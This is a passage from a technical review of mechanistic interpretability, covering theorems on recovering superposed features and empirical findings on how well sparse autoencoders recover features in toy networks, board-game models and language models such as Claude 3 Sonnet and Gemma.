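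Suppose, for example, that four features share three dimensions and exactly two are active at a time. Every activation vector then lies on one of six planes through the origin, one for each pair of features. Each feature belongs to three pairs, so its direction lies on three of these planes. Two planes whose pairs share no feature also meet along a line, but no third plane contains that line. The four feature directions are therefore the only lines where three planes meet.

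This picture also shows what can go wrong:

- **Too few samples.** Any two activation vectors lie on some plane through the origin, so it takes at least three on the same plane to notice it.
- **Too little variety.** If the first feature only ever occurs with the second, its direction lies on a single plane, and nothing distinguishes it from the other directions on that plane.
- **Too much overlap.** If two directions nearly coincide, so do some of the planes, and a little noise hides the difference.

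Classical theorems guarantee recovery under these conditions. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012), Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright proved that about n log n samples determine the features when there are as many features as dimensions and their values are random and sparse. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds the features when at most about √n are active in each sample. Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra extended the guarantee to more features than dimensions in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014). The feature directions may overlap by no more than about 1/√m, and somewhat fewer than √m features may be active in each sample. Two activation vectors that share an active feature tend to have a larger dot product, so the algorithm links pairs with large dot products and looks for densely linked groups.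 The vectors in each group share a feature, whose direction the algorithm can then estimate.

These theorems apply only when features are active in nearly random combinations, and the features of a text are not. Later uniqueness results drop this requirement, and some also hold when the number of features is unknown. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that suitable data determine the smallest set of features that explains them, even when there are more features than dimensions.

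Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose that one dictionary describes every activation vector exactly, using at most k of its n features at a time, and that every set of k features occurs together with sufficiently varied values. Among dictionaries that meet their stability condition, no other can describe every vector exactly with the same n and k, and none can do it with fewer than k active features. A dictionary with fewer than n features must sometimes use at least 2k of them. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents a single word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, this person would need a second word that removes the sidewalk, and would have done better with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

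Requiring the data to contain every combination of features is a very strong assumption. There are more than 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million, so no collection of texts contains them all, and some features, such as "the whole text is French" and "the whole text is German", exclude each other. Peng and colleagues also prove a result with weaker assumptions, for dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Such a dictionary recovers the most common features first, and a larger one recovers more, provided that the number of active features is set correctly and no feature in the data always comes with another. They extend this result to hierarchies, in which a general feature is active whenever a more specific one is.

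### Why features should be linear in the first place

All of this assumes that the layer represents features linearly. But the world's variables reach a network through data such as images or text, which depend on them in complicated ways, and the network then transforms them again. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that when independent variables are mixed nonlinearly, finding independent quantities in the data isn't enough to recover the original variables.

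Suppose that two independent variables both follow the standard bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. If we rotate each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, points at any given distance stay evenly spread around a circle, so the cloud's distribution doesn't change. The new coordinates are therefore also independent and bell-shaped, but each is a nonlinear mix of both original variables. We can't tell which pair is the real one, however much data we have. The same construction works for any continuous independent variables, because we can first transform each one to follow a bell curve.

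In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar theorem for methods that try to learn one variable per dimension from unlabelled data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

Labels can supply the missing information. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine three steps into an argument that researchers can recover a network's features:

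1. A network trained to classify its inputs represents the underlying variables up to a linear transformation.
2. Sparse coding separates the individual variables from this linear mixture.
3. Tests of interpretability check the result, since nobody knows the true variables.

The reasoning behind the first step is short. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, suppose that the true probability of class y, given the variables z, is proportional to e^(w_y · z), where w_y is a list of weights for that class. The network has its own weights u_y and assigns a probability proportional to e^(u_y · h(z)), where h(z) is its last layer of activations. If the network's probabilities are exactly right, then for any two classes y and y′,

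(u_y − u_y′) · h(z) = (w_y − w_y′) · z.

The right side is linear in z, so everything about h that affects the output must also be linear in z, however complicated the mappings from the variables to the input and from the input to the activations.

There is some direct evidence that representations add up in this way. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, describes adding an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activations for a picture of both. The effect was statistically significant over ten examples, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

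The same version also acknowledges a gap between the first two steps. The theorem behind the first step assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are variables, so it doesn't apply when the network has fewer, which is mainly when sparse coding is useful.

Zhou and Klindt show that a network's last layer can determine every hidden variable even when it has fewer dimensions than there are variables. The class probabilities may depend on only a few independent combinations of the variables. If the last layer has at least as many dimensions as there are such combinations, the part of it that affects the output is linear in the variables. If the variables are also sparse and the combinations pass the independence test for sets of 2k, the activations determine every variable. In simulations, a decoder that knew the linear map and exploited sparsity recovered the variables almost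 perfectly. When dictionary learning had to find the directions itself, the recovered variables had a correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones when one variable was active at a time, and a lower correlation when more were active.

In this repaired version, compression is possible because the labels depend on the variables only through a few combinations. The result doesn't cover a layer with fewer dimensions than there are relevant combinations. For that case, Zhou and Klindt prove that the best network is generally nonlinear. In their simulations with eight relevant combinations, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and both were nearly perfect at eight or more. However, the proof assumes that the variables can take any combination of values within some region, so it doesn't apply to exactly sparse variables, the case on which superposition depends.

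### When the training objective rewards the wrong answer

Even if the data allow only one sparse description, a particular method may not find it. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activation vectors, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. For example, an autoencoder with 2m units can perfectly reconstruct every activation vector of m neurons, without learning anything about the hidden features, by giving each neuron one unit for positive values and one for negative values. Limiting the autoencoder to fewer than m active units for each input rules out this solution, but not every wrong one.

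In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyze the objectives of sparse autoencoders and related methods when features are very rare. They find that an autoencoder with more units than there are features can reach zero error on this simplified objective in many ways, some of which recover no true features. Training can also get stuck before the error reaches zero.

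In their example, two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the more active of two units may be on. The first unit responds equally to both features and outputs their average, (1/2, 1/2), while the second never responds. The squared error is 1/2 for each feature. Small changes to the reading weights alone or to the writing weights alone can't reduce it, so training doesn't immediately push the second unit into use. This helps explain why restarting units that never respond is useful in practice. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some of the autoencoder's directions to known features, which helps by adding information that reconstruction doesn't provide.

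An autoencoder can also find the right directions but misread the values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an optimal solution for autoencoders that read and write along the same directions, when the features are arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons. It uses the true feature directions and returns ReLU(WᵀWf). For three colours with brightnesses (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), it returns (0.3, 0, 0), so two of the colours are lost.

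No decoder could have recovered that pattern, because (0.4, 0.2, 0) has the same activation vector. The pattern (0.4, 0.2, 0), which has only two active colours, is a fairer test. The autoencoder again returns (0.3, 0, 0), whereas the optimization, with negative values excluded, recovers it correctly. The autoencoder fails because it computes all the feature values in a single step.

Cui and colleagues prove that their autoencoder recovers the features exactly in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every nonempty input has just one active feature. In this limit, the best solution is also unique if the autoencoder has exactly as many units as there are features. These conditions are much stricter than those of compressed sensing, which allows many features to be active at once. But if the autoencoder fails to recover the feature values because too many features are active, the directions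 remain intact, so a researcher could keep them and use a better decoder to read the values.

### Answers that exist but take too long to find

Balas Natarajan showed in 1995 that finding the sparsest pattern that explains an activation vector is NP-hard in general, even when all the directions are known. Checking every set of 20 features out of a million, for example, is infeasible. Compressed sensing is consistent with this result because its guarantees require the directions to have properties that are missing in the hard cases. Random directions have those properties, but a trained network's directions are not random. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, for example, features that always occurred together had neighbouring directions when dimensions were scarce. We don't know whether a language model's directions have the required properties, and testing every set of 2k directions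 to find out would be as infeasible as testing every pattern.

It is harder still to learn a function's hidden directions from examples that one did not choose. Suppose that a function has the form

g(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + … + σₙ(vₙ · x),

where each vᵢ is a direction and each σᵢ can be any reasonably smooth response to it. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, reviews strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn such functions in general from random examples. Some of this evidence applies even to a single direction. It concerns algorithms that work by estimating averages over the data, which most learning methods do.

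### Choosing the inputs

Stronger guarantees are possible if the researcher can choose x and observe g(x). Liu proves that an efficient algorithm can then recover the directions, up to sign and a small error, even when there are more directions than dimensions. The algorithm tolerates a little noise and requires only that the directions be distinguishable and the responses nonlinear.

Linear responses don't work because they merge. The sum 2(v₁ · x) + 3(v₂ · x) equals (2v₁ + 3v₂) · x, so even unlimited queries reveal only the combined direction. Nonlinear responses leave separate traces. For instance, the function

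ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

has three directions in two dimensions. Its graph has a crease wherever one of the ReLUs switches on, which is along the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0. Each crease is perpendicular to one of the directions, so finding the creases reveals all three.

Earlier algorithms looked for such creases and therefore worked only for ReLUs. Liu's algorithm handles other responses by breaking the function down into waves. A function that varies only along v is made entirely of waves that run along v, so in the space of possible waves, those of the whole sum lie on n lines through the origin, one for each direction. The algorithm measures how much of the function lies in large regions of this space, discards those that are nearly empty, and divides the others until it has located the lines.

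A researcher can make similar queries by writing chosen values into one layer of a network and recording the output. This could separate features that always occur together in real text, because the researcher can test activation vectors that no text would produce. But Liu's guarantee applies only if the layers after that one compute something close to a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction. The later layers of a language model combine features, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

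### What "recoverable in principle" means

A feature is recoverable in principle if the information about it is present and identifiable, however much data and computing time it would take to find. These conditions cover two of the four questions about recovery. A third is whether anyone could find the answer in a reasonable time. The theorems divide among these questions as follows:

| Result | Question it answers | Answer |
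|---|---|---|
| Independence of every 2k directions | Presence | Sparse activation vectors determine the feature values |
| Compressed sensing | Presence and computation | An efficient method finds the values if the directions are known and suitable |
| Width needed by one linear map | Presence in a form that one layer can use | Needs nearly k² dimensions to work for every pattern |
| Uniqueness of sparse dictionaries | Identifiability | One answer, if features occur in enough combinations |
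| Classical dictionary learning algorithms | Identifiability and computation | Efficient for random sparse patterns and spread-out directions |
| Nonlinear mixing of independent variables | Identifiability | Many answers without further assumptions |
| Linearity of the best classifier | Identifiability | Variables known up to a linear mixture, if the layer is wide enough |
| Best solutions for sparse autoencoders | Whether one method succeeds | Guaranteed only under extreme sparsity |
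| Recovery by queries | Identifiability and computation | Efficient for sums of nonlinear responses |

No theorem answers the fourth question, whether the result helps a person understand the network. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than any mixture of features, and propose measuring interpretability with tests such as word intrusion, in which people see a list of words that a unit responds to, plus one outsider. If they can pick out "elephant" from "one, two, three, elephant", the unit's meaning is probably clear.

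But the right choice may depend on what the person has in mind. Asked for the odd one out in "apple, orange, android", someone thinking of fruit will pick "android", while someone thinking of operating systems will pick "orange". A complete list of clear features can also leave out how they fit together. If a network represents a scene as the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a blue triangle beside a red square gives the same sum as a red triangle beside a blue square.

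## What sparse dictionaries recover from trained networks

Nobody can check whether a large language model meets the conditions of the recovery theorems, so researchers have trained dictionaries on real networks and examined the results. They have also tried the same methods on artificial data and board games, where they know what a good dictionary should recover.

### One pass through a sparse autoencoder

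To apply dictionary learning to a language model, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and store the activation vectors x from one layer. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild those vectors. Its units are called latents. A latent belongs to the dictionary, whereas a feature belongs to the network, and the question is how well the two correspond. Each latent has a reading direction eᵢ, a constant bᵢ and a writing direction dᵢ. The autoencoder processes an activation vector in four steps:

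1. The encoder computes eᵢ · x + bᵢ for every latent.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these values to zero. The simplest rule is a ReLU. The results are the latents' activations, zᵢ.
3. The decoder adds up the writing directions to get x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c, where c is a constant vector.
4. During training, gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss |x − x̂|² + λ Σ zᵢ|dᵢ|.

The second term of the loss penalizes activity, which keeps most latents at zero. It includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making zᵢ small and dᵢ long.

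In the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions, suppose three latents read and write along the colours' directions, with every bᵢ at −0.1, c at zero and λ = 0.2. Pure red has the activation vector (1, 0), and its dot products with the reading directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Adding bᵢ gives 0.9, −0.6 and −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0.9, 0 and 0. The decoder returns (0.9, 0), and the loss is 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19. If every bᵢ were zero, the reconstruction would be perfect but the loss would be 0.20. Training therefore favours a dictionary that reconstructs red as slightly weaker than it is.

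This bias is called shrinkage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured it by keeping an autoencoder's choice of latents for each input and re-optimizing only their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5 percent on average. They hardly changed in an autoencoder that used the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values and needs no penalty.

Most other variants also change the sparsity rule. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Matryoshka autoencoders instead change the loss. They use an ordered list of latents and train the first few to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, along with several longer portions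 that also start at the beginning of the list. This pushes general concepts to the front.

After training, each latent's writing direction is an estimate of a feature direction. To find out what a latent means, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common, often with a language model's help.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early dictionaries came from very small transformers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens:

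| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to discussions of brain science, and others to tourist attractions or transport infrastructure. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and even in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Some responded to abstract concepts, such as sarcasm and errors in code. Rarer concepts tended to have a latent only in larger dictionaries.

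Templeton and colleagues also changed latents' values while the model was running. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Changing latents related to deception, sycophancy and bias altered the model's output in the expected ways. Templeton and colleagues warn that finding a latent for lying doesn't show that a model lies, since a model also needs such a concept to process stories about liars.

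The interventions show that these directions affect the model's behaviour, which matching texts alone could not show. But steering along a direction that only roughly matches a feature would have a similar effect, so successful steering can't establish that a latent is one of the model's own features. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries are incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents capture the model's computations.

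### Finding planted features

A dictionary's accuracy is easiest to check on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK found only 3. A feature counted as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also found almost none. The three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, so they might seem successful to someone who didn't know the true features.

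The test was demanding because the data had only 100 dimensions. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k) gives about 101, even before multiplying by a constant. But TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs failed because of how they search.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6 percent of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three designs each recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. Each of the four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features produce about 55 percent of the variance, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

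Real features also form hierarchies and tend to occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds these properties into a dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. The paper recommends dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any dictionary trained on it has latents.

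The F1 score measured how well each latent detected its closest feature. If precision P is the share of a latent's activations in which the feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent is active, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The best autoencoders, which were Matryoshka autoencoders, averaged about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information could be extracted linearly.

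Matching pursuit reconstructed activations best but scored poorly at finding the features. As the feature directions became more crowded, its reconstruction improved further while its feature recovery got worse. A more powerful encoder can use accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct an activation vector without finding the right features.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, and the Matryoshka autoencoders came last. The team used a different measure of recovery and different training settings, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a ranking that can reverse like this is a poor guide to which design would work best on a language model.

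### Reading a chessboard

Board games are a step closer to language models, because the network learns its own representation but researchers know the true state of the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two transformers with 512 dimensions. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. Both received only lists of moves, without board positions.

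The chess network should know facts such as "there is a knight on f3". With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are 768 facts of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage takes the latent that best detects each fact and averages these latents' F1 scores. Board reconstruction uses every latent that indicates some fact with at least 95 percent precision, and measures how well all of them together recover the position. The best scores were as follows:

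| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifiers with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage is an average F1 score, so a coverage of 0.48 does not mean that the dictionary found 48 percent of the facts. For example, one latent might be active in half of the positions with a knight on f3 and a second latent in the other half, with neither active otherwise. Each would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the best F1 score for this fact would be only 0.67, even though the two latents together detect the knight perfectly. The large gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many latents respond to a piece only in particular kinds of position.

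The dictionaries therefore recovered most of the board, but usually did not represent each fact with a single latent. The low scores for untrained networks show that the autoencoders captured something the networks had learned.

Othello may be an unusually hard case for sparse methods. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in a smaller Othello network, dictionaries for the late layers used close to 128 latents at a time, about as many as the network had dimensions. Late in a game, most of the 64 squares hold a disc, so many facts about the board are true at once. A code this dense doesn't meet the theorems' requirement of at least two dimensions for each active feature.

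### A perfect match that never fires

A latent can point in exactly the right direction and still never respond to its feature. Bal demonstrated this with a toy network of 32 features and 8 dimensions, like the ones Elhage and colleagues studied. The network represented 22 features and dropped the rest. A TopK autoencoder with 128 latents, four active at a time, had a close match for all 22, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

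Bal then presented each feature alone and removed its matched latent. The latent was active for 20 of the features, so removing it could affect the output. For the other two, it was not active in any of 500 trials, although its similarity to the feature was above 0.999.

Both cases involved two features with opposite directions. One latent pointed along feature 1 and therefore directly away from feature 8. Bal's matching rule ignored signs, so it assigned the latent to both features. Latents can't have negative activations, so this one activated for feature 1 but not for feature 8. But when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the network's output for feature 8 rose. A latent may therefore be useful for steering a network even when it can't be used to monitor it.

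The matching rule may account for much of this result. Feature 8 is active on 5 percent of inputs, with a value between 0 and 1. If its direction has a length of about 1, failing to reconstruct it would add about 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.017 to the squared error. But autoencoders with these settings had a total error of only about 0.011, so other latents were probably reconstructing feature 8 and were missed because the rule kept only the closest direction.

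According to the abstract, up to 77 percent of recovered features were inert in a deliberately poor autoencoder. That figure is 17 of 22 closest matches, few of which passed the similarity threshold. In a later run of the same test, 18 features passed the threshold, and 3 of them were inert.

Bal also tested a public dictionary for the language model GPT-2, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Only 7 had a matching latent, even with a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. The test also depends on Bal's estimate of each concept's direction, which came from eight positive and eight negative prompts.

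### Dictionaries with random directions

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers judge its dictionaries indirectly. They commonly test whether a description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. They also test whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as a person's profession, and whether changing latents can edit one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

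Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these measures can tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They trained ordinary autoencoders on the open language model Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which some directions were random. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Identifying concepts with one latent | Editing facts |
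|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Writing directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Writing directions random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Reading directions random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents in the second row predicted which texts activate them with 0.88 accuracy, versus 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't guarantee that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

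This is a serious problem for claims based on the scores, but the random dictionaries were still partly trained. In the second row, each writing direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction r. It could still become 0.8r + 0.6v, where v is the direction of a real feature perpendicular to r. Its similarity to the feature would then be 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The reading directions were also free to change, so a latent could learn to respond to exactly the right inputs. With completely fixed directions from the same starting distribution, the variance explained was only 0.43, compared with 0.79.

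The scores also have a baseline of 0.5, not 0. Guessing identifies a concept half the time, and an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 because it leaves the target fact unchanged but preserves all the others. In a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so a random dictionary that matches them there does little better than no edit.

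Noise makes small differences hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly scored the same dictionary with different random seeds. On the test that identifies concepts with one latent, differences between single runs were unreliable below about 0.035, which is larger than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the table. Using 113 datasets instead of 5 reduced this threshold to 0.004. Two other popular measures had a more serious problem than noise, because their scores could fall as a dictionary trained for longer.

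In Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance every time, identified concepts significantly better in 21 of 30 cases and edited facts significantly better in 20 of 30. Training therefore improves the dictionaries, but the usual scores are a poor measure of how much of a model's structure the dictionaries have found. Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

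### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. A latent for the letter L, for example, might be replaced by one for capital L and another for lower-case l. This can reduce the loss, because each narrower latent can include details that its own cases share. In Chanin's tests of a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, classifiers limited to one latent identified concepts with 0.72 accuracy, while those allowed five reached 0.85. Splitting is probably one reason for the difference, although some of the concepts may never have been single features of the model.

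Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions p and q, both of length 1. The word *short* then has the activation vector p + q. Two accurate latents would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent along (p + q)/√2 can produce the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so it incurs a lower sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" latent still activates for other words that start with S, but not for *short*, because the latent for *short* has absorbed that feature.

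The reconstruction is perfect in this example, so measuring the error won't reveal the problem. A researcher who looks at the texts that activate the "starts with S" latent will see only words that start with S and may not notice the exception. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that wider and sparser dictionaries have higher rates of absorption, so a bigger dictionary may not solve the problem.

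### Different seeds, different latents

If a dictionary found a network's true features, training it again from another random seed should give the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) shows that this often doesn't happen. In dictionaries with 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared between seeds. TopK dictionaries varied more between seeds than those trained with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, although TopK did best on the planted features.

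The latents that vary between training runs may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare words or spellings.

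Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest that the instability may arise because some features occupy a plane instead of a single direction. Many sets of directions within a plane can reconstruct its points about equally well, so dictionaries trained from different seeds learn different sets. The plane is recoverable, even though no particular latent in it is. Comparing latents one by one would then exaggerate the disagreement between two dictionaries.

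### What the dictionary leaves out

Every dictionary leaves some of the activations unexplained. The ones for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, which leaves up to 35 percent unexplained. Some of this may come from rare features that have no latent. These features contribute so little to the average error that adding latents for them would barely reduce it. Shrinkage also adds to the unexplained variance, as does any structure that isn't a sum of a few directions.

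The size of the residue is a poor indicator of how many features are missing. In the experiment with planted features of varied frequency, the residue was 29 percent of the variance, but most designs missed more than 90 percent of the features.

### Circles and curves

Some features don't lie along a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a plane of the activation space. A circle suits a variable that returns to its starting point, but it doesn't fit a dictionary in which each latent measures the amount of one thing.

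If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, and their directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.62. A dictionary could represent them perfectly with seven latents, one active at a time, but the list of latents wouldn't show that the days lie on a circle or that Monday comes after Sunday. A researcher would have to notice this from the angles between the latents' directions.

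A continuous variable that the network represents as a circle, such as the time of day, is harder for a sparse dictionary to capture. Seven evenly spaced latents, used one at a time, would miss about 6.5 percent of the squared length of points on the circle on average. With 14 latents, this falls to about 1.7 percent. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a larger dictionary can keep splitting the circle into smaller arcs, none of which is a separate thing in the network. The same difficulty arises with beliefs about several hidden states, which fill a triangle or another solid shape.

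### The network's features and the world's variables

Splitting, absorption and missing latents are failures to find what a network represents. A dictionary can also score badly because the network represents the world in terms the researchers did not expect.

In networks trained on board games, Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents usually describe the position from the point of view of the player to move. Most people would describe a chess position by the color of the pieces, as in "a white knight is on f3", but a latent is more likely to represent "my knight is on f3". This suits a network that predicts the next move, because the same rules then apply to both players. If they had tested every position, a perfect latent for "my knight is on f3" would have seemed to be an unreliable detector of white knights. They avoided this problem by testing only positions in which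 white was about to move.

They also found latents that wouldn't appear on a list of pieces and squares. One responded when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. A network might also have a feature for a common arrangement of several pieces but none for each piece alone. A dictionary that correctly captured that network's features would have low coverage.

When features are planted, the planted directions are the correct answer by definition, so a poor score means that the dictionary failed. In the board games, the labelled classifiers' scores of 0.98 and 0.99 show that the activations contain the information about the board, so missing information does not explain the coverage of about 0.5. The dictionary may have split the network's features, or the network may have divided the board differently from the researchers. One could test this by changing the value along a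 classifier's direction and along the matching latents, and comparing how well each predicts the network's next moves.

For language models, even the list of variables is uncertain. When a dictionary has no latent for a concept, the network may lack the concept, spread it over several features, or represent it in a way the dictionary does not capture.

### Are sparse autoencoders worth using?

The strongest practical objection to sparse autoencoders is that simpler methods often do better. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which dictionaries did worse than baselines at tasks such as steering a model or detecting a concept. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar negative results and gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Classifiers trained on labelled data also beat the best dictionaries in the tests with known answers, both on the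 chessboard and on planted features.

Defenders of sparse dictionaries can reply that a classifier needs someone to name the concept and label examples, which is easy for "a knight on f3" but impossible for a concept nobody has thought of. A researcher can use a dictionary to find candidates for such concepts, then test them with labelled data and interventions. A dictionary used this way doesn't have to be complete or unique. Paulo and Belrose similarly call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

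Accepting this reply means giving up much of the original aim. If a dictionary is only a source of hypotheses, the absence of a latent for deception, for example, is no evidence that a model lacks the concept. Absorption also makes it risky to infer that a concept is absent because its latent is inactive, even if the latent is reliable when it does activate. Bal recommends testing each latent separately for its intended use, whether monitoring or steering, and repeating the tests whenever the dictionary is retrained.

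Better methods might still achieve part of the original goal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested dictionaries on artificial data in which features are directions by construction, and the dictionaries still made mistakes. They conclude that the main problem lies in the autoencoders, not in the assumption that features are directions, which researchers often blame for poor results. They therefore see a strong case for improving the autoencoders. Their result shows that the autoencoders have faults of their own, but it can't rule out further difficulties in real networks, such as circular features, which the artificial data don't contain.

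It is also hard to tell whether an improvement on artificial data will carry over to trained networks. Of the four designs Korznikov and colleagues tested, TopK was by far the best at finding planted features. On Gemma's activations, however, the gap in scores between dictionaries with random directions and fully trained ones was about as small for TopK as for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial data. But their control showed that these scores barely distinguish trained directions from random ones, so the scores could hardly have revealed the advantage even if it had carried over.

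## Recovering circuits from the weights, or training them apart

Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't explain a network's computation. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for female subjects and another that predicts the word "her". We still couldn't tell from the dictionary how the network uses the subject's gender to choose the pronoun, because that happens in the weights and nonlinear functions between the two latents.

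The next step is to calculate how strongly each feature acts on every other. If one feature writes along direction d and a later one reads along direction e, the strength of the direct link between them is e · d. Researchers call this number a virtual weight, because the network never stores it separately. In superposition the directions overlap, so nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the link is useful. For example, when the three colours share two dimensions, a neuron that reads red has a link of −1/2 from green.

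In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) counted these links in a one-layer transformer. They trained a transcoder to get features for its MLP, the block of ordinary neurons in a transformer layer. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. The network's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights.

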